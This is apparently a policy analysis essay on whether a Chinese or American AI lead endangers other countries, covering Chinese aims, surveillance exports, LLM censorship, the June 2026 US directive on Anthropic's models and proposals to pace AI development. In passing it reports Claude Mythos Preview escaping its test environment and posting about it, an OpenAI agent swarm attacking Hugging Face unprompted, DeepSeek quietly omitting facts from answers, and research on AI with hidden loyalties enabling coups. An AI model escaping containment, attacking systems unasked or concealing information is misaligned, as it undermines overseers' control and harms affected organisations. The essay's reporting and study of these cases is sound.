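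*Containment of China won't be successful* (Chan, 2026), a column in China's state-owned press, defends these changes as a way to stop foreigners from using Hong Kong to put pressure on the mainland. Officials in Beijing may well see them that way. But even if the motive was defensive, the policy was not restrained, since it took away Hong Kong residents' ability to elect an opposition. Both cases also bear on the commitment problem, because Beijing broke a written promise to leave local institutions alone once it had the power and a reason to do so.

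Taiwan is the most likely next case. It has 23 million people and an elected government, and Beijing has never ruled out taking it by force. *What Does China Want?*, a post in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that much of China's military build-up is meant to make an assault or a blockade possible. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, finds that Chinese authorities treat Taiwan mainly as a political problem and have shown little interest in risking a war. Both could be true, because a government can prepare for a war it would rather avoid. Beijing once promised to send no troops or administrators to the island after unification, but it left that promise out of its 2022 policy paper on Taiwan.

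Taiwanese people have good reason to fear that China would replace their political system. Taiwan's case doesn't show that Americans face the same danger, unless there is some reason to think China would also do this to countries it doesn't claim as its territory.

### Bases, treaties and budgets

Most of Panickssery's figures on military reach are accurate. He correctly counts one Chinese mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. He also counts one foreign base, in Djibouti, which is slightly low because The Washington Times (2024) reports that China secured access to the Ream base in Cambodia in 2023. His figure of more than 700 American bases includes many small sites, and stricter definitions give a little over a hundred. The United States has far more bases than China by either count, and it has treaty allies across Europe and Asia.

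He puts Chinese military spending at 1.7 per cent of GDP, compared with 2.1 per cent for France and 3.4 per cent for the United States. These figures match the usual international estimates, but a large economy can buy a powerful military with a small share of its GDP. China spends almost $300 billion a year, according to figures in Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post about the debate over Chinese aims. The United States spent $810 billion in 2023, though lower wages and prices in China make the real difference smaller.

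Panickssery's one clear error is his claim that the United States spends 1.2 per cent of GDP on foreign aid. Aid was about a quarter of 1 per cent of GDP, and 1.2 per cent was roughly its share of the federal budget.

These numbers are better evidence of what China could do today than of what it would do with a large lead in AI. A country with one or two foreign bases can't easily occupy distant states, but it might have so few because it doesn't want to control those states or because it hasn't yet been able to build more.

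### What Chinese officials say

In *What Does China Want?*, the political scientists Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) tried to infer China's intentions from its official texts. They analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, partly by computer, and tracked the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a "status quo power" concerned with its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and that its limited aims have changed little in more than a century.

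Their shorter essay for Foreign Affairs, *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), reports that the phrase about the East rising, which American commentators often quote, had appeared in only 32 articles in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. Across 176 speeches in which Xi referred to the United States, the dominant theme was cooperation. The three scholars also read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers and found no stated wish for China to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

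Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the texts show what China says it wants, which may not be what it actually wants. Kang and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, arguing that the texts at least show what the Party wants its own people to believe, since it teaches the same message in schools. Gruffydd-Jones replies that the leaders may not believe it themselves.

Pekingnology defends the method by arguing that a message repeated to 1.4 billion people constrains leaders, because visibly contradicting it would hurt them politically. The harm may be small in a country where the government controls the press. For almost three years Chinese media praised the policy of eliminating Covid-19, and in December 2022 they began explaining why the country no longer needed it. A reader of the newsletter adds that rising powers rarely announce plans to dominate others. Imperial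 Japan, for example, called its empire a "co-prosperity sphere".

The counting also has a more technical weakness. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correspondence*, a set of replies, that Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms. A search for speeches that name the country will miss many hostile ones, which would make cooperation look more common as a theme than it is.

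Kang and his colleagues have a stronger case on China's conduct, which is better evidence than its speeches. In the 1960s China gave up more than 500 square kilometres to settle its border with North Korea. It signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. The Qing empire covered 13 million square kilometres at its height. China today covers 9.4 million, and it does not demand most of the difference back from Russia, Mongolia and the Central Asian states.

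Roy answers that China's remaining claims were already vast, so it had little need to invent new ones. It has added some anyway, most notably in Bhutan. He also thinks conquest is the wrong test, because most of China's neighbours are afraid that it will use its military and economic power to gain a veto over their policies, much as the Soviet Union did with Finland during the Cold War. Finland kept its elections and its market economy throughout, which shows that a state can be coerced in this way and still keep its political system.

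### Help for other autocrats

Weiss argues that China has made the world safer for autocracies without trying to create more of them. China and Russia use their vetoes in the UN Security Council to shield governments from pressure over human rights. China also lends to countries that can't or won't meet other lenders' conditions. Its aid tends to follow its political interests, whether or not the recipient is a democracy. It has also turned against autocrats when protecting them became too damaging to China. For example, before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, it persuaded Sudan to accept peacekeepers in Darfur.

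Beckley and Brands (2022), in *China’s Threat to Global Democracy*, describe much of the same conduct but see more ambition behind it. They think Xi wants to roll back democracy overseas because revolutions spread from one country to another, as they did in eastern Europe in 1989 and the Arab world in 2011. They say China practices "democracy prevention" by spending billions of dollars a year on media, advisers, hackers and bribes to support autocrats and divide democracies.

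In both accounts, the Party's main concern is its own survival. But a ruling party that feels threatened by the mere existence of successful democracies could call almost any action against them defensive. How far it would go depends on how threatened it feels and what it can get away with, and an AI lead would change both.

China also promotes its own model directly, though less often. In 2016 Xi said that China had a "solution" for people looking for a better way to organise society. The next year he told foreign leaders that China would neither export its model nor ask others to copy it. In 2022 a leadership school opened in Tanzania with about $40 million from the Chinese Communist Party's academy for officials. It trains members of the ruling parties of six southern African countries. Axios reported in 2023 that Chinese teachers there were telling students that a ruling party should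 stand above the government and the courts.

That is political instruction, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's promise. But the six parties sent their members willingly, and all of them had governed since independence or the end of white rule. One, South Africa's African National Congress, lost its majority in the 2024 election and formed a coalition with its main opponent. Weiss also doubts that other countries could copy the Chinese system, because it depends on a huge domestic market and a party that reaches into every part of society.

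### Who wants Chinese surveillance

Anthropic states that China's export of surveillance technology has helped autocrats abroad stifle dissent. Beckley and Brands report that Chinese companies were selling or operating surveillance systems in more than 80 countries by 2020. These sales could mean that Beijing is spreading its form of government, or that foreign rulers are buying tools they already wanted.

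The best data on this come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which covers 1,636 deals for facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. The paper compares China's sales with American sales of the same technology, and with China's exports of other advanced technologies. If autocracies simply bought more from China in general, they would buy more of those other technologies too.

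Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, but they were no more likely to buy it from the United States or to buy other advanced Chinese technology. They were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest. These purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

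The timing suggests that foreign demand drives much of this trade, since a ruler who buys cameras after a wave of protests is responding to a problem at home. Weiss cites a Tanzanian deputy minister who said in 2017 that he admired China for blocking foreign social media and regretted that his own country couldn't yet do the same. China contributes by making the equipment good and cheap. Its police were early and generous customers, and their contracts gave Chinese companies money and data to improve their products.

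Chinese promotion probably also plays a role. State banks lend money for the projects, and Beckley and Brands say Beijing can make surveillance equipment a condition of a loan. The deal data don't distinguish rulers who asked for a system from those who accepted it as part of a package. They also can't show that the cameras caused the decline in institutions, because a government that is becoming more repressive would both buy cameras and weaken its courts.

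The effects of a Chinese surveillance system depend on the politics of the country that buys it. Ecuador began installing a Chinese-made monitoring system in 2011. A new government took office in 2017, investigated alleged abuses of the system and invited The New York Times to look through its records. The system made repression easier for whoever held power in Ecuador, but it did not determine who held power.

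### Censorship in Chinese AI models

Chinese law requires AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. Some of the resulting censorship remains when they offer the same models abroad.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's 32 per cent, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. This held in English as well as Chinese, which suggests the developers did more than train on censored Chinese text.

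Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers to 646 sensitive prompts. DeepSeek often included sensitive facts in its reasoning but omitted or reworded them in its answers. The answers tended to leave out material on government accountability and public protest. Unlike a refusal, these omissions are not visible to someone who reads only the answer.

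Censorship varies a good deal by model and language. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Later that year it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking censored heavily in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company that censors less for foreigners is probably censoring to comply with domestic law rather than to convert foreigners.

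Foreign developers can also retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer the forbidden questions. Most developers won't do this, so a homework helper that a school in Nairobi builds on a Chinese model may give pupils an evasive account of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Such answers are the most concrete support for Senator Cruz's claim that the winner's values will end up in the world's AI. They affect what people learn about China far more than how people are governed, and they already occur even though Chinese models are less capable than American ones.

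### Critics and companies abroad

China often openly pressures foreigners over what they say. In 2018 American Airlines, Delta and United removed references to Taiwan from their websites at the Chinese government's insistence. After Australia called for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China put steep tariffs on many Australian exports. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million each for information leading to the arrest of eight activists living overseas.

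Much of Beijing's pressure abroad falls on people of Chinese descent. Weiss describes how Beijing has bought or pressured Chinese-language newspapers in other countries to suppress criticism of the Party. She wrote in 2019 that there was no evidence of illegal Chinese interference in American elections. In Canada, a public inquiry concluded in January 2025 that China was the most active foreign state meddling in the country's democratic institutions, though it found that foreign interference had not decided which party governed.

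AI makes this kind of pressure easier to apply, and a state doesn't need a lead in AI to use it this way. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code for a tool that searched Western social media for posts about Chinese protests. A state with such tools could monitor critics in dozens of languages.

Nearly all of these cases concern subjects the Party considers its own business. Beijing wanted the airlines to stop treating Taiwan as a country and had no interest in how Americans choose their president. Such demands still leave people in democracies somewhat less free. A much stronger China could demand the same silence from many more companies, and might come to consider many more subjects its own business.

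### Whether aims grow with power

A sceptic can accept the evidence of China's restraint but argue that it was too weak to behave otherwise. Beckley and Brands argue that states discover new interests as they gain the means to pursue them. They quote the strategist Nicholas Spykman, who wrote that very few strong and dynamic states have stopped expanding or set modest limits to their aims.

Panickssery himself raises the best counterexample to his view, the United States. In 1895 it probably had the world's largest economy but an army of fewer than 30,000 men, and a European might have thought it harmless. In December 1897 President William McKinley told Congress that annexing Cuba by force would be "criminal aggression". The United States went to war with Spain four months later. By early 1899 it had annexed Hawaii, taken Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, and was fighting Filipinos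 who wanted independence. In 1915 it occupied Haiti, where it stayed for 19 years and introduced a constitution that let foreigners own land.

McKinley's speech shows the risk of inferring a country's future conduct from its leaders' words. Someone who studied American presidential messages up to 1897 might well have concluded that the United States was a status quo power. McKinley even kept to the letter of what he had said, since the United States never annexed Cuba, but it did make Cuba include in its new constitution an American right to intervene.

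The example is less surprising than it first appears, however, because the United States was already aggressive before its power grew. It had taken about half of Mexico's territory in 1848 and had spent the century seizing land from Native Americans. Its new victims were weak states and the colonies of a declining empire. It did not attack Britain or Germany, let alone try to replace their governments.

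If superiority alone makes countries aggressive, an American lead in AI should worry the rest of the world as much as a Chinese one. Someone who fears only a Chinese lead needs to explain what makes China different. Beckley and Brands argue that the difference is autocracy, because an autocracy can't feel safe in a world of democracies, however strong it is.

China tried hardest to spread its ideology when it was poorest, which is evidence against the premise that a more powerful China would impose its political system on others. During Deng Xiaoping's visit to Singapore in November 1978, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew told him that China's neighbours feared it because of its support for rebels and its broadcasts to them. China closed the Malaysian rebels' radio station in 1981 and cut back its aid to insurgents over the following decade, just as its economy took off, because its new leaders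 wanted trade. The change also shows how quickly a new leader can alter China's foreign policy, and a later one could reverse it.

Since about 2010 China's growing strength has mainly affected how hard it presses old claims. Doshi and his colleagues argue that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities. China has built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, and its ships regularly enter waters around islands that Japan controls. Parulekar (2026) writes in *China in the Indo-Pacific* that in January 2026 China increased the pressure on Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines while improving its relations with other countries in the region. The analyst Claus Soong sees signs that Beijing is testing how far it can go now that the American government is less committed to its Asian allies.

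Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* similarly distinguishes China's core objectives, which it describes as largely unchanged since 1949, from the strategy for protecting them, which has changed. If those objectives stay the same, a Chinese lead in AI would most endanger the places China already claims. China's aims may still expand later, but the evidence for that comes from other countries' histories.

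### What a much stronger China might do

Past restraint is weak evidence of how a government would act once it no longer feared retaliation. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that China has limited aims and that it has larger aims but is waiting until it can pursue them safely. If its aims were limited, China would have had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding wars of conquest against foreign countries since 1980. If it were waiting, the chance might have been 80 per cent, because aggression would have ended the trade that made it rich. Since no such war occurred, the analyst should raise the probability of limited aims only from 50 to about 54 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why four peaceful decades persuade some people but not others.

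China's treatment of countries that can't resist it is better evidence than Xi's speeches. Mongolia is a democracy of about 3.5 million people that sends most of its exports to China and was once part of the Qing empire. When the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, China suspended talks on a loan and imposed new fees on goods crossing the border. Within weeks the Mongolian government said it would not let him come again. China had won a concession over Tibet, but it left Mongolia's elections alone. The case isn't a perfect test, because Russia's presence on Mongolia's other border may have discouraged China from going further.

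A China with a decisive advantage might treat the United States similarly. It could demand that Washington stop arming Taiwan, withdraw from its Asian bases, lift its export controls on chips and silence Chinese exiles. Americans would lose a great deal, but they would still elect their own government, even though it would have to comply with these demands. Imposing one-party rule on them would be much harder and would serve no aim that Beijing has pursued abroad in the past several decades.

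The analogy could fail because the United States, unlike Mongolia, could catch up. A Chinese government that had overtaken it might want to prevent that permanently, and might decide that this required a compliant government in Washington. China would then have a motive to transform the American political system even if it had no wish to spread communism. The same reasoning applies to an American lead.

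The character of one ruler would also matter more in China than in the United States. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online debate, argues that voters, courts and a free press limit what an American government can do with advanced AI, whereas the Chinese Communist Party faces much weaker checks. Xi is 73, and nobody knows who will succeed him. If an AI advantage lasted for decades, studies of what Xi wants would be of little use in predicting how his successors would use it.

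### Control inside China

The claim that AI would entrench the Party's rule at home has much better evidence and doesn't depend on these guesses about foreign policy. Anthropic, which warns that AI could replace human enforcers, cites Xinjiang, where the authorities have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Weiss reports that the authorities held as many as a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps there.

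*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the four economists who studied surveillance exports, examines the use of surveillance technology inside China. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and the purchases reduced later unrest. To check that the technology was responsible, the economists tested whether fine weather, which usually brings out more protesters, had a smaller effect where the police had bought more AI, and found that it did.

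In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite state surveillance, and a few people called for Xi to resign. The police used phone records to trace some of the protesters. The government also dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks, so it still responded to pressure, whether from the protests or from the economic damage and the spread of the virus. Better AI would let the police identify protesters sooner, perhaps before they reached the street, and would leave the Party with less reason to make concessions.

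Hong Kong is a discouraging precedent for those who hope that a Party with nothing left to fear would relax because it no longer needed to police every critical remark. By the end of 2021, the protests there had stopped, most opposition leaders were in prison or abroad, and Beijing had a legislature it could rely on. In March 2024, that legislature unanimously passed a second security law, with life sentences for treason and insurrection.

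## What the leading government might do with its lead

Unlike the atomic bomb, which the American government owned from its first test, the most advanced AI belongs to companies, so a government may not know it has a lead until a company tells it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI the year before. He warns that the laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do, and that governments could be unprepared for a breakthrough. A company can also use a model internally for months before announcing it.

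Companies have reasons to exaggerate too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. By contrast, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Repeated false alarms may well lead officials to ignore an accurate warning.

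A Chinese government in the lead might be slower to see its AI as a weapon. According to Transformer, Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and they have made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power into one project. Once they saw AI as a weapon, they could act quickly, because China already has a policy of moving useful civilian technology to its armed forces.

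### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find flaws that would let them run their own code on someone else's computer, and woke up to a complete, working attack. The model also escaped from its closed test environment and posted details of the escape online.

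Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave a few dozen organisations a version to find and repair flaws in their own software. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* lists eleven of them, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The defensive benefit came quickly, with Anthropic reporting in May that the makers of the Firefox browser had fixed more security bugs in the previous month than in all of 2025.

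Chinese analysts noticed at once. One, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* quotes people familiar with the matter as saying that officials in Beijing worried such models could be used against China. Chinese companies also began to advertise answers to Mythos. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports one firm's claim that it was finding flaws on nearly the same scale, and OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* describes Tulongfeng, a system from the security company 360.

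It is hard to say exactly when anyone matched the model. By 12 June Anthropic was arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that a newer Mythos-class model had found in one demonstration. But those flaws were simple, and Anthropic had an interest in playing them down. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was still far behind at hacking in July. Epoch AI's October estimate would make GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, roughly equal to the best American models of March or April. That suggests a lead over China of about half a year in this one skill, and probably a much shorter one over other American companies.

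### Six uses for a lead

How the leading government should use its lead depends on how long the lead will last, and each of the main options fails in a different way if the government misjudges this.

| Option | What it assumes about the lead | If the lead is shorter than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the best models | It lasts long enough for defenders to repair what the AI finds, which may take only weeks or months | Rivals attack systems that nobody has repaired yet |
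| Take control of the developers | It outlasts the disruption of the takeover | The rival catches up during the reorganisation |
| Spend it on safety | It is at least as long as the delay, and someone can measure it | A less careful rival moves ahead |
| Bargain from strength | It outlasts the talks and the period in which the rival must keep its promises | The rival stalls until it has caught up |
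| Share the benefits with partners | For years, partners can't get anything as good elsewhere | Partners switch to the rival's technology |
| Exploit it before it closes | It is large now but about to shrink | The rival is able to hit back |

A government can combine some of these uses, but any months of the lead it uses for one are unavailable for the others. If it uses all of a six-month lead for safety testing, it has no lead left to bargain with.

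### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 the Trump administration tried the first option and came close to the second. On 2 June the president signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, Anthropic received a directive based on export-control law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive required the company to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends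 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The episode shows how officials learn about a model they don't own. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted senior officials to the model the day before. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made it give restricted information about cyberattacks. The government was also concerned about unauthorised Chinese access. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it is a large investor in Anthropic and builds its own models. Anthropic replied that the government's letter gave no details and that the company had seen only a narrow trick that exposed minor, already known flaws. It said the same standard would halt nearly every new model.

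*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then OpenAI had responded to them by limiting its own release. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and it waited until 8 July for permission to release the model more widely. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

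Critics on the left and the right say the programme is not really voluntary. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order in fact created an involuntary system of preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy", made company by company without clear rules. The government has since publicly asked for less. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its instructions to the companies as press ahead, project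 optimism and "police yourselves".

So Washington can stop the release of a model within hours, but on limited and disputed information. It did not take over anyone's research. A full takeover would be slower and riskier, since researchers might leave and projects would stall while new managers learned the work. If the lead were only a few months, a badly run takeover could lose more time than the government hoped to protect.

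Restricting access could also drive foreign users to a rival's models. The June order treated a British bank no better than a Chinese one. Fortune (2026) observed that the order might push users towards open models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, because no government can switch them off. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, similarly warned that limits on release could help Chinese firms win foreign sales.

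### Anthropic's "favorable terms"

Anthropic wants the US government to lengthen its lead and then use it to bargain. The company's May 2026 paper says that democracies need a lead to "achieve favorable terms with authoritarian states". In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In this scenario, the lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and "strategic competition".

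The paper does not list the terms, and "strategic competition" could cover almost anything. The Chinese government would concede far less by accepting rules for AI testing and a trade agreement than by giving up its claim to Taiwan. The policies the paper does list are meant to keep the lead: closing loopholes in chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers, and promoting American AI abroad. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, had told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most significant factor the United States could control.

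Suppose the American lead was six months in May 2026 and those policies aimed to extend it to 12 months by June 2028. Over those 25 months, Chinese laboratories would have to make only as much progress as American laboratories make in 19. That seems possible if the controls work well or if AI starts to speed up AI research. A 24-month lead would require holding Chinese laboratories to seven months' worth of American progress over the same period, which would mean nearly stopping them.

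Some critics think pursuing such a lead undermines the agreement it is supposed to make possible. The new American AI plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that this line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks on safety go best when the American advantage is large. The two claims are compatible up to a point. A government that is far behind may be more willing to sign an agreement, but the commitment problem is also worst when the gap is large.

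### Slowing down by the size of the lead

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a different use for the lead. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

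His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access its employees have, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Bauschard, the plan comes with the condition that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

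If the follower keeps its own pace, this condition limits the leader's total delay to the length of its lead. A leader that is four months ahead and stops completely uses up its lead in four months. At half speed the lead lasts eight months, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 16. In every case the leader arrives four months later than it would have at full speed. But Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability. By his own rule, the United States could gain that much time only with a lead as large as the one Anthropic wants for 2028, or with China's cooperation.

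He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. This could be true if Chinese laboratories slowed down too, either by agreement or because they had less to copy. But nobody knows how much of their pace depends on copying, or therefore how much American laboratories could slow down without losing their lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a reply published by Forethought, thinks Amodei's condition measures the wrong thing. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is in computing power, of which the US has about nine times as much as China. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. It could match the Chinese pace with less than a third of its chips and put the rest into safety and security. If China put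 half its computing power into research and an American project used the same amount, the US would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

Parrack adds that hurrying has not sped up development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations of its agents' misbehaviour. Slowing down would also give laboratories time to protect themselves against spies.

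The figure of 1.9 is hard to reconcile with recent history. If American laboratories had done research 1.9 times as fast for two years, their lead would have grown by about 11 months, but it barely grew. Copying may have cancelled the advantage, or chips may have begun to matter this much only recently. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't, or if export controls failed. Pooling is the bigger problem for the estimate, because the advantage of 3.5 to 1 applies to individual laboratories.

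Others object to pacing on simpler grounds. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would benefit China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the company winning it should set the speed. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Amodei seems to have accepted some of this criticism. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still wanted to seek agreement with China while keeping the chip controls.

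### Sharing, and the temptation to act first

A leader can also try to make its rivals want to join it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei returns to his plan for a coalition of democracies. Members would defend one another against AI attacks, and each would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over its own affairs. This places more demands on a lead than any other option, because what the coalition offers has to stay clearly better than the alternatives for as long as it takes to win people over. Partners must also trust the supplier not to cut off their access, which a foreign company that had built its business on Fable 5 lost without warning one evening in June.

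The same essay contains the strongest reason to fear a leader. Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. This analogy equates three years of AI progress with more than four centuries of progress in weapons, and he gives no calculation for it. But a government that believed it would be tempted to act before its rival caught up, as some Americans were before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The temptation is greatest when a lead is large but brief, because a government can achieve little with a small lead and loses little by waiting if its lead will last.

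Mythos Preview came closer to these conditions than any earlier AI model. Anthropic wrote that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used the model to break further into critical American infrastructure. By the same logic, an American agency with the model could have broken further into critical Chinese infrastructure.

Neither Anthropic's paper nor the accounts by ChinaTalk, the Council on Foreign Relations and OODA Loop describe an American attempt to use the AI lead to coerce China. They describe Chinese anxiety and a company giving its best hacking tool to defenders. This is weak evidence of restraint, since a spy agency would not announce a break-in and a government might deliver a threat in private. The anxiety alone may have helped American negotiators. Still, the known record of 2026 resembles that of the American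 atomic monopoly, when Washington made very few threats. In the months when its advantage in hacking was probably greatest, the government's most forceful known use of its power over AI was to shut down an American product.

### What would restrain an American government

O'Rourke counts 70 American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, so a rival has reason to ask what would stop the United States from trying again with better tools.

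American law restrains a president more at home than abroad. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system for AI unless Congress had authorised it. The administration got much of the same effect by applying export controls that Congress had authorised for other purposes. Abroad, a president who wants the CIA to act covertly has to sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, but the committees can't veto the operation. The armed forces don't need a finding to attack a foreign network, the kind of operation where AI helps most, because in 2018 Congress classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity. The Pentagon normally has to notify Congress of the most sensitive operations within 48 hours, but the attack may be over by then.

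Allies have more leverage over American AI than they had over the atomic bomb. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. Any of them could in theory refuse to supply a government bent on a reckless confrontation with China. But they would lose their largest customers, and the chips already in American data centres would keep working. Allies could act more quickly by refusing access to their territory, but that may not be enough. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the troops invaded from Kuwait instead.

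Public opinion usually restrains governments slowly. Most Americans supported the invasion of Iraq when it began and turned against it over the next few years, after seeing the casualties. A secret attack on Chinese networks might never have effects that voters could see. They could more easily punish a confrontation that led to visible retaliation, such as power cuts, and a president who expects this may hold back.

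Companies can also refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did in late 2025 and early 2026, when it fell out with the Pentagon over the use of Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", apparently to punish it and intimidate others, even while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. One company's refusal does little to restrain a government when a competitor will take the contract. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order was partly revenge for this dispute, though the Center for American Progress allows that another administration might have done the same.

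All four restraints would be weaker against a Chinese government in the lead, which also has few allies to lose.

### When AI replaces the staff

Both governments still depend on people to carry out their orders. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army groups, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Party imprisoned him, and other officers led the army in. It would have taken many refusals to stop the army, and a ruler can never be sure beforehand how many there will be.

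Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues, argues that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would end a leader's dependence on them and let a very small group seize power. It identifies three dangers: AI that is loyal to one leader rather than to an institution, AI with loyalties hidden from its other users, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

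The paper is about domestic coups, but its reasoning also applies to coercing a foreign state. Planning a campaign against another country's networks and weapons takes many analysts, engineers, lawyers and officers, any of whom might object or talk to Congress or a newspaper. If a plan needs 1,000 people and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but it shows why a secret is easier to keep with a smaller staff.

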